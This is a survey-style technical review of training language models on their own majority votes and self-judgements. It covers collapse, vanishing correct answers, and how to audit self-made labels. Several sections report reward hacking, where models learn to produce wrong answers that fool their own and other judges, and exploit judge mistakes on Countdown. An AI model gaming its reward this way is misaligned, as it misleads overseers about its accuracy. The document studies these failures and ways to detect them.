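One explanation is that with 30 problems, the model's answers to each one can soon become unanimous, so all the advantages are 0 and training has little further effect. With thousands of problems, the model keeps reaching ones on which its answers disagree, and each of these pushes it to become more consistent. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model eventually gives the same answer to every problem because this is easier than settling each one separately.

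He and colleagues give a similar explanation based on how far the model moved from its starting point. After 600 updates, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They think that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour mainly on those problems, while training on a large set changes it everywhere. The measurement fits this explanation, but the model trained on 512 problems could also have diverged more because it had already begun to collapse.

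They also trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 itself. Accuracy rose and then remained stable, and the model also improved on AIME 2024. Test-time reinforcement learning was designed for this kind of training, which they recommend as a safe use of such rewards.

The exact limit will differ between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did as well with majority labels as with true answers on 919 AIME problems, although 512 problems made the smaller model collapse. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on 1,351 multiple-choice questions. Other models collapsed on just 30 problems.

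### Small sets with wrong majorities

A small training set is most likely to cause harm if nearly all its majority labels are wrong. He et al. tested this by sampling 64 answers to each DAPO problem and choosing 32 problems on which a wrong answer won more than 40% of the votes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems with eight rollouts each.

One or two of the 32 majority labels were right at a few early steps, because a vote among eight answers can miss the most probable one. After 100 steps, none were right. The model became steadily more consistent in its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose slightly. Accuracy stayed between roughly 4% and 6% on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one of the 30 problems, and between roughly 33% and 38% on AMC 2023.

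Wang and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost none of its majority labels were right. The majority answer's average vote share approached 100%, the labels stayed wrong, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

These results are mostly compatible, because the two groups measured accuracy on different problems. Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same problems it had trained on. If a model learns to give the same wrong answer every time to each of 30 problems, its accuracy on them has to be zero. The same thing happened on He and colleagues' 32 training problems, and all of their gains were on other problems. It is unknown whether the smaller model also got worse on other problems. Testing it on AMC, where it began at 22.0%, would have helped to answer this.

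The fall to zero was also small in absolute terms, because the model started at 0.8%, or about eight right answers in 960 (32 rollouts on each of 30 problems). Training removed those eight, as the sharpening formula predicts for right answers that rarely occur.

The models' starting accuracy also differed. He and colleagues picked 32 problems that their model got wrong, but the model solved about a third of the AMC problems. Becoming more decisive in general could help it on problems where its most probable answer was already right. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no such problems on AIME 2025. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the two models that collapsed on AIME 2025 had started below 1%, while the three that started at 2.4% or higher all improved. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only 30 problems, those of AIME 2024, but their much stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did not collapse.

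The training procedures may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used fewer problems for each weight update, a choice that made training less stable in the other experiments. Neither group varied the starting accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much each difference mattered.

A small training set therefore protects a model mainly from the kind of collapse that spreads to every question. It does not protect the model's answers to the questions in the set, so a wrong majority answer is still harmful when a developer wants answers to those particular questions, as in test-time training.

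### When correct answers disappear

On some questions, the right answer wins the majority vote early in training and then disappears. Lin and colleagues studied this by following each problem through training in three models. They measured the "flip rate", the share of problems whose majority label changes from one step to the next, which can be computed without an answer key. They also used the true answers to record how often the right answer won the vote.

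For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues looked at the problems that the model got worse at during training or never solved. The right answer won about 58% of the early votes on these problems but almost none in the final third of training. About 41.1% of the sampled answers were right while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were after it fell. Once the right answer was lost on a problem, it rarely came back. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window".

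The sharpening formula shows why this period can be short. If a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the right one 0.30, a vote with few rollouts could go either way, and each win makes the winning answer more probable. If the wrong answer wins the first few votes, its probability rises to 0.93 and the right answer's falls to 0.03. The right answer will then hardly ever win, although the model could produce it at the start. In this early period the majority is not yet stable, so the theorem does not determine which answer will prevail.

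The flip rate usually fell before accuracy did, but a falling flip rate shows only that the vote has settled, which also happens when the right answer wins. The window was most noticeable for problems that a model initially solved in 30% to 70% of its attempts, and short or absent for problems it almost always or almost never solved.

Lin and colleagues also counted the problems on which models got better or worse. Across their models and two of the test sets, they classified 44.5% of problems as reliably solved from the start, 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, 53.8% were degraded and 0.2% newly learned. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. They conclude that rising average accuracy hides widespread damage, particularly in weaker models.

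The figures for Llama are hard to reconcile with its overall accuracy. The degraded problems lost 0.63 in accuracy on average, and only the newly learned ones gained, so the model's average accuracy should have fallen by at least 34 percentage points (0.538 · 0.63 − 0.002 · 0.76 ≈ 0.34). But Lin and colleagues also report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different sampling settings or different points in training. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same model and test set, probably using their own modified training method, and found that the model kept or recovered about 90% of the problems its first vote had solved.

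The 53.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the damage. There is stronger evidence that some correct answers win early votes and later disappear, which Wang and colleagues also observed on a smaller scale. Average accuracy can hide these losses if the model improves more on other problems.

### The time until collapse

He et al. propose comparing models by when they collapse. They train each model on majority labels and record the "Model Collapse Step", the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. At that point, nearly every rollout matches the majority label and nearly every majority label is wrong.

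They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. OLMo-2-7B collapsed after 34 steps and Qwen3-8B-Base after 383. When they trained the same models with true answers instead, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 0.42 points for OLMo-2-7B and 17.08 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. Models that collapsed later generally gained more from true answers. Measuring the collapse took 1.19 billion generated tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with true answers.

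The order of the models predicted these gains better than a common method of comparing how often a model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 256. But seven models from three families are a small sample, and differences between the families account for much of the pattern. The evidence on size is also mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 stayed stable longest among the seven models above, but in another comparison by the same researchers, Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B.

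He and colleagues say the measure needs no ground truth, but their definition compares the rewards with true rewards. A developer without an answer key could look for a sudden rise in the majority reward, which coincided with the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. This sign is less certain, because the reward also approaches 1 when the model's answers to a small set of questions settle without a general collapse.

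### Gains that do not need correct labels

The gains on problems outside the training set do not prove that the majority labels were informative, because random rewards might produce part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning even when the rewards are imperfect or spurious, including rewards unrelated to correctness.

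Such gains may come from a model learning to finish its answer and put it where the parser can read it. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from self-made rewards to learning the right output format. This might explain part of the large improvement in Qwen3-4B, since a solution that never reaches a readable answer counts as wrong. Training may also make a model rely more on a style of reasoning that already works well for it. He and colleagues found Qwen models more stable than Llama models under majority rewards, and consider this consistent with the results on spurious rewards.

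Another possibility is that a model has already seen some of the test problems. Wang and colleagues cite research on memorisation and contaminated test sets as a reason for caution. Earlier exposure is less likely to explain the gain of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, because that competition took place after the model's release.

A comparison with true answers cannot separate these effects. Majority labels and true answers might both raise accuracy by ten points when random rewards would have raised it by eight. A developer could better measure what the majority labels contributed by training another copy of the model on random rewards, with the same data and number of updates, and comparing the two copies. The choice of labels matters in the long run, since training with true answers kept improving models past the point where majority training caused a collapse.

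*MILES* gives a different reason why wrong majorities may do little harm. Its language model stays frozen, so training never changes the answers that determine the vote. When the sampled answers to a question agree, the system adds reasoning steps to its memory and trains small classifiers to predict when each step will help. When the answers disagree, the classifiers choose which stored steps to show the model.

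With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 53.7% for a plain majority vote to 60.3%. Training the classifiers only on truly correct rollouts made no detectable difference (see the first section). A wrong majority can lead a classifier to recommend a poor step, but the model is frozen, so it does not become more likely to repeat the wrong answer. The model also has no shared final answer to learn.

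The result may not hold for weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini is fairly accurate when its answers agree, so probably few of the labels were wrong, and *MILES* acknowledges that agreement may be a poor guide when the model performs badly. The memory mainly helps with questions on which the answers disagree. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the system treats the question as a reliable example, and nothing triggers a search for another answer.

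## Training against the model's own verdicts

Majority rewards work only where a program can compare final answers. For essays, advice or proofs, a developer can use the model's own verdicts as the reward. The model answers a question, judges its answers, and learns to produce more like the ones it accepted. Majority training concentrates probability on an answer the model already favours, while training on verdicts can also lead the model to new wrong answers that it judges to be correct.

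### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built this loop around Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to score a reply. Then they repeated four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four replies to each request.
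3. It scores each reply out of 5, three times, and the procedure averages the scores.
4. The replies with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and DPO makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

The researchers ran the loop twice, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. GPT-4 then compared each new model with its predecessor on 256 requests. The first-round model won 55.5% of its comparisons and lost 11.7%, and the second round brought a similar gain. The researchers also compared replies to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and saw the same trend.

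The model also became a slightly better judge. Its scores put pairs of replies in the same order as human rankings 78.7% of the time before the loop and 81.7% after it. The examples of scoring had helped much more, raising this figure from 65.1% to 78.7%. Yuan and colleagues had kept only the examples whose scores agreed with human rankings.

The loop did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes such methods as weak in mathematics. The average length of replies more than doubled. Judges often prefer longer replies, so some of the gain may reflect this preference. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop can cause reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

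### The hidden answer check

Reward hacking is easier to measure on questions with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop on GSM8K and used the answer key only for auditing, never in prompts or training.

In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. As judge, it then scored each answer from 0 to 1, given the question, the final answer and the working. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. DPO trained the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question.

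Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode and made it reply in a fixed format with only a final answer and a short trace. This kept its accuracy near 20%, far below what the model can do when it reasons, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. On the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs, training raised the acceptance rate from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

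The gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction 1 − m of the right answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so the acceptance rate is

p = a · (1 − m) + (1 − a) · f.

Subtracting a gives the gap:

p − a = (1 − a) · f − a · m.

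Before training, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 · 0.651 − 0.209 · 0.036 = 0.507. After training, the gap averaged 0.735. More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a. This bound follows from the definitions, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. How close the gap comes to the bound is an empirical question. The table calculates the bound from accuracy before training, so it also assumes that accuracy does not fall.

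| Set-up | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The third row comes from a single run, tested on a variant of GSM8K. The gap there is small mainly because few answers were wrong. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong ones, so using its verdicts to filter out errors would have missed more than half of them. On TruthfulQA, the gap is negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

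### More convincing errors

Zhou repeated the training with rewards from the answer key to find out whether the verdicts or the training method had inflated acceptance. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. In the same comparison, rewards from the judge raised acceptance by 0.14 but did not change accuracy.

The same weights are used to answer and to judge, so training might only have made the judge more lenient. To check this, Zhou used the original, untrained model to judge wrong answers to 128 sampled questions from before and after training. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The newly accepted ones were shorter on average and neatly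 laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

These answers also misled judges that were not used in training. The table gives the false-positive rates of several judges on Qwen3-4B's wrong answers in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
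| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.438 | 0.552 |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three of its members did, yet it accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. If the members had made their mistakes independently, it would have accepted about 47% in this run (0.906 · 0.568 · 0.918). The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone, which accepted 56.8%. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three members accepted only after training, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted.

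Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Training had reinforced features that several models mistake for signs of correctness.

The effect does not appear in every run. With Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge, acceptance rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed level, but acceptance did not rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, showed a weaker effect than Qwen.

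Selection alone can produce a similar gap. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou picked the one the model judged best. With one program per problem, the acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. With 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### When the judge gets worse too

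If the model gets worse at judging its own answers during training, that can add to the damage. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* while training Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers. They used GPT-5's verdicts as ground truth, and at the start of training the model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time.

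Over three rounds of training with these verdicts as labels, the share of answers that GPT-5 approved rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then repeated the training after flipping some of the correct labels. When the flips lowered the initial agreement to 80.6%, the approval rate rose by only 0.3 points. At 72.1% agreement, the approval rate fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% it fell to 11.6%.

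They also separated the direct harm of the wrong labels from the harm done by a worsening judge. They gave two versions of the model the same first update, then kept the original judge for one and used the judge that training had changed for the other. At 72.1% initial agreement, the approval rate fell by a further 0.1 points with the original judge and by 12.8 points with the changing one. Most of the later damage therefore came from the feedback between answering and judging.

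A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse even without any flipped labels. Its verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 71.8% of the time, and its approval rate fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. This fits the pattern, though Zhu and colleagues found that the level of agreement needed differs between models and tasks. A developer also needs an outside judge to measure the agreement. Flipping labels at random may understate the harm from a judge that always accepts the same kind of error.

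Freezing the judge prevents this feedback but does not correct the judge's existing weaknesses. Zhou's more convincing answers misled both the original judge and judges from other model families.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the candidate answer as correct only if the two matched. On the same sample of 128 questions, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer the whole time.

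Hiding the candidate answer from the judge worked equally well. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones, both before and after the model's training. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This stopped the false improvement, but accuracy stayed essentially flat.

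The judge's own accuracy limits how many errors this method can let through. Let s be its accuracy on the questions that the candidate answers wrongly, and suppose it reaches its own answer without being influenced by the candidate. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, which cannot happen more often than it makes any mistake at all. So

f ≤ 1 − s.

Zhou calls this the independence bound. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so the bound is 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because the judge's few mistakes seldom matched the candidate's. The rate of 0.719 is far above the bound, so the judge told to solve the problem was not reaching an independent answer. The candidate may have influenced it, or it may have skipped the calculation.

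The 93% explains much of the success. The model that wrote the candidate answers did so with its reasoning suppressed and was right about 20% of the time, so the judge was in effect a much better solver. A developer who had such a judge could use its answers directly. Normally, the model answers as well as it can before it judges, so s describes its second attempt at questions it has just got wrong. If the second attempt also fails on 90% of them, the ceiling is 0.90.

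The 18 repeated errors in the 100-question example are the extreme case. A judge that answers those questions the same way will give the same 18 wrong answers and accept all of them. This procedure compares two attempts by one model, much like a vote with two rollouts, so it also misses errors that both attempts share.

On Zhou's coding problems, committing first widened the gap when the judge was a poor solver. With 16 candidates, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. It fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, and the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than Qwen3-8B.

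Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, also found that judges struggle on questions they cannot answer themselves. To address this, they gave the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. With good references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written references. When a judge commits to its own answer before grading, that answer serves as its reference, so the verdict depends on the answer's quality.

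Part of the improvement may also come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the tests on Gemma's answers, the judge that scored a visible answer could write at most 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problem first could write 2,048, with its reasoning mode on. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

### Countdown

On some tasks, the judge can check an answer without first solving the problem. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 72, one solution is (25 − 7) · 4. Finding this expression takes some searching, but the judge can check it by doing the arithmetic and confirming that each number appears once.

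He and colleagues used this task to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on the models' own verdicts, and the training did not collapse. They used 4,000 puzzles for training and another 1,000 for testing. Both models reached higher accuracy when the reward was their own verdicts than when it was low uncertainty in their answers.

Around step 200, the share of rewards that matched the true ones dropped, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting the judge's mistakes. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, while the number of truly correct solutions kept rising. Training can evidently succeed with less accurate verdicts than Llama-3.1-8B needed on safety questions. However, a later decline on Countdown is still possible, because the runs lasted only 500 to 600 steps, and the most stable settings with majority rewards took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

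He and colleagues tried two sets of checking instructions, both of which asked whether the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B improved only with the longer set, which also told it not to look for an expression of its own. The version already trained to follow instructions improved with both. It started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%.

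Telling the judge not to solve the puzzle is the opposite of Zhou's repair, but it makes sense for Countdown. A puzzle can have several solutions, so a correct expression may differ from the judge's. Solving the puzzle is also harder than checking an answer, and a judge that failed to solve it could reject a good answer. The judge can instead check the expression directly against the rules.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and proofs

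Proofs are harder to check than Countdown expressions, but a judge can still examine them step by step. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and judge proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They started with two kinds of human labels and eventually had the model label new proofs automatically.

For the first kind, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier, the model in its role as judge, then learned to describe the flaws in each proof and score it. Its reward for the score was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's.

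This reward depended only on the score, so the verifier could earn all of it by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reason. Experts therefore created a second kind of label by rating the verifier's written analyses. The researchers used these ratings to train the model in "meta-verification", checking whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its scores.

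With both skills in place, the procedure for labelling a new proof runs as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model checks m times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw passes, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

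This procedure entirely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that, in quality checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

Repeated checking helps more here than in a majority vote, because a few analyses can expose a flaw that most miss. Suppose one real flaw is enough to mark a proof down, and each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding it. Most of 16 analyses would almost certainly miss the flaw, but the chance that all 16 miss it is only 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. If the verifier never recognises that kind of flaw, however, more analyses won't help, and the proof gets a 1.

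The model assessed its proofs poorly when it wrote and assessed them in the same reply. It tended to rate a proof as correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the model's self-assessment at 0.24. The combined score is 0 for a worthless proof that the model presents as perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof that it scores correctly and whose flaws it describes accurately, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment.

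Experts graded the final model's contest proofs, so the results do not depend on its own verdicts. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 verification attempts, and on the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that a trained verifier can judge difficult proofs. But the results reflect the whole system, including the expert labels, so they do not show how much the automatic labels contributed.

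The experts' scores also taught the verifier how heavily to penalise each flaw. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of models that grade human mathematics solutions, found that the models were often too generous to a plausible approach or a correct final answer. They sometimes gave too high a mark even when they named the student's main error. A model may therefore need training in scoring even when it can find the errors.

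### When judging is easier than answering

On many questions, a judge has to do the same work as the model that answered. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. When a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake in its own solution 39.1% of the time.

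Better solvers were generally better judges, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the judges' accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

Mistakes by stronger models were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while stronger ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake. So a model that improves at solving problems may become a better judge and still find its own remaining errors harder to detect.

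Judging is easier than answering when the question provides a test that a wrong answer will fail, and applying the test takes less work than finding the right answer. Countdown has such a test, and so does factoring a large number, where the judge can multiply the proposed factors to check them. Proofs only partly meet this condition, because the judge can check each written step without inventing the proof but must also notice any case the author left out.

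The final answer to a school word problem, such as 42, usually can't be checked by itself, so the judge has to check every step of the working or solve the problem again. A second solution helps if the judge reasons more carefully than the answerer did or makes different mistakes. For an isolated fact, such as Masahito Noto's sport, judging is no easier than answering, because there is nothing to calculate.

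## Checking and correcting self-made labels

More rollouts reduce the sampling noise in a vote, but not consistent errors, where the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. A developer also needs steps that can find consistent errors, and a reasonable order is:

1. Get ground truth for a random sample of the most confident labels. This measures both kinds of error but removes neither.
2. Withhold or weaken labels that rest on a small majority. This reduces sampling noise and removes the less stable consistent errors.
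3. Ask the question in other words, or have the model compare its candidate answers. This can remove some consistent errors.
4. Check answers with evidence from outside the model, such as a program. This removes consistent errors that the check can detect.
5. Compare the answers with a second model's. This removes consistent errors that the second model does not share.
6. Audit the remaining labels again.

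### Auditing the confident labels

Suppose a procedure has confidently marked the answers to 10,000 questions as correct. The developer draws 200 of these questions at random, looks up or works out the real answers, and finds 14 false labels. The estimated share of false labels is p = 14/200 = 7%. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

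With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 4% to 11%, or roughly 400 to 1,100 false labels among the 10,000. The size of the pool hardly affects the percentage interval, which would be nearly the same for a sample of 200 from a million labels.

If a developer checks 100 randomly drawn labels and finds no errors, about 3% of all the labels could still be false. When a share p of the labels is false, the chance of finding no errors in 100 random draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3%. To rule out a false share above 1% with 95% confidence, the developer would need to check 299 labels and find no errors.

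The sample should come from the most confident labels, because repeated errors are concentrated there, and it should consist of individual questions rather than rollouts. Sixteen rollouts on one question share a majority label, so 200 rollouts from 13 questions are little better than a sample of 13.

The developer should also read the false labels to see whether they share a topic. If ten of fourteen errors concern one topic, that topic needs its own audit. A random sample can miss a small topic entirely. If a topic makes up 1% of the pool, a sample of 200 questions has a 13% chance of including none about it.

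Sampling new rollouts on the 14 questions helps separate the two kinds of error. If a different answer wins the vote, the original error probably came from sampling noise. If the same wrong answer wins again on 12 of the 14 questions, a larger vote would correct only about two of the labels.

If a developer chooses a threshold using ground truth and then checks the resulting labels against the same ground truth, the labels will look more accurate than they are. It is safer to choose the threshold on one half of the audit set and measure the labels' accuracy on the other half.

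### When to stop training

During training, the developer can compare the model's own reward with its accuracy on the audit set. If vote share or acceptance keeps rising while audited accuracy stalls or falls, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version. Zhou's experiment on GSM8K would have met this condition, because acceptance rose while accuracy stayed level.

The checks have to be frequent. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority labels for 14,000 competition problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose, then collapsed after about 50 updates. A developer who checked every 100 updates would have missed the peak. Stopping at the collapse step described earlier is too late, because almost none of the rewards are correct by then.

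Small audit sets make these comparisons noisy. At an accuracy of 50%, an estimate from 200 new questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. Using the same questions at every check removes much of this noise. Suppose the model now gets 20 questions wrong that it got right at the last check, and eight right that it got wrong. If losses and gains were equally likely, 20 or more losses among 28 changes would occur only about 2% of the time. Frequent checks produce more false alarms, so it makes sense to confirm a drop in accuracy at the next check before stopping.

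The audit set should include questions from inside and outside the training set, because accuracy can fall to zero on the training questions while staying steady on the others.

Some published comparisons already depend on this kind of check. *What If Consensus Lies?* reports a score of 14.5% for majority training on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, but that was the peak score, reached before accuracy dropped. A developer without ground truth would not have known which version to keep.

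### Withholding and weighting labels

Small majorities are often wrong, and a common training method gives them extra influence. It divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If a fraction f of the rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of

√((1 − f)/f).

A rollout that matches the majority label has a normalized advantage of 0.65 when 70% of the rollouts match, but 3 when only 10% do. Each matching rollout therefore changes the model more when the majority is weak.

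The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* marks the top answer "correct" only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also gives an answer a negative label if the answer has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it, measured by the average entropy of its next-word probabilities.

In an earlier example, ten rollouts gave the wrong answer 12 three times, the right answer 15 twice, and five other wrong answers once each. Under these rules, no answer gets a positive label, because even the most common answer has only 30% of the votes. The five single answers can get negative labels, while 12 and 15 get no label. Training then moves the model away from the rare answers without rewarding 12.

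With 32 rollouts per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 16.8% with ordinary majority training to 26.9%. The average over five test sets rose from 41.6% to 49.3%, but 5.4 of those 7.7 points came from Minerva, where majority training had collapsed.

The negative labels contributed more than the stricter rule for positive ones. Without the negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 8.4% to 1.2% on AIME 2025 and from 41.5% to 37.7% on AMC. Removing the stricter rule, which requires a minimum majority, lowered the AIME score to 3.9% but slightly raised the AMC score.

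The rule can also withhold too many labels. On Minerva, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 29.5% with the selective method and 31.6% with plain majority labels. It lacked some of the physics knowledge it needed, so its answers were scattered. Differences in rounding and notation split the correct answers further, and few of them received enough votes for a positive label.

Yu and colleagues' method trains on every distinct answer as a possible label and gives more weight to answers with more votes. If fewer than three of 16 rollouts agree, it makes all 16 less likely. Each question also has a fixed weight based on how often the starting model's answers agree, so growing agreement during training cannot increase the question's influence.

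The label-free method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six test sets from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for majority training and 51.4% for training with true answers. The near tie with true answers depends on one set, the science and engineering part of MMLU, where the label-free method was 7.2 points ahead. On the other five sets, it averaged 44.9%, compared with 46.9% for training with true answers. With OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, the label-free method reached 35.8% and training with true answers reached 39.6%.

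When the researchers went back to a single majority label but kept the other two parts, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%. Raising the minimum agreement from three rollouts to five or eight also sharply reduced accuracy. Choosing this minimum well requires ground truth.

These methods reduce sampling noise and the influence of weak wrong majorities. They do not protect against a wrong answer that wins 90% of the votes, because it passes every threshold and gets a large weight.

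### Why false "correct" marks do the most damage

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examine what happens when a model rewards its own confident mistakes. They measure how far the rewards are from the true ones, how closely the rewards follow the model's preferences, and whether they are mostly too high or too low. The first and third measures require ground truth, so a developer could calculate them on an audit set.

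The average error of the rewards shows what vote-share weighting can and cannot do. In the example with 12 and 15, majority labels give five of the ten rollouts the wrong reward, for an average error of 0.5. If each rollout instead earns its answer's vote share, the average error is

(3 · 0.3 + 2 · 0.8 + 5 · 0.1) / 10 = 0.3.

If nine of ten rollouts give the same wrong answer and one is right, using vote shares instead of majority labels only lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.9. When the majority is right, vote shares increase the error, for example from 0 to 0.26 when the votes split seven, two and one.

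Tan and colleagues then corrected some of the rewards during majority training, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a set of artificial arithmetic problems.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of the false "correct" marks | 66.6% |
| 30% of the false "correct" marks | 75.4% |
| 50% of the false "correct" marks | 83.1% |
| All false "correct" marks | 96.0% |
| All false "incorrect" marks | 74.8% |

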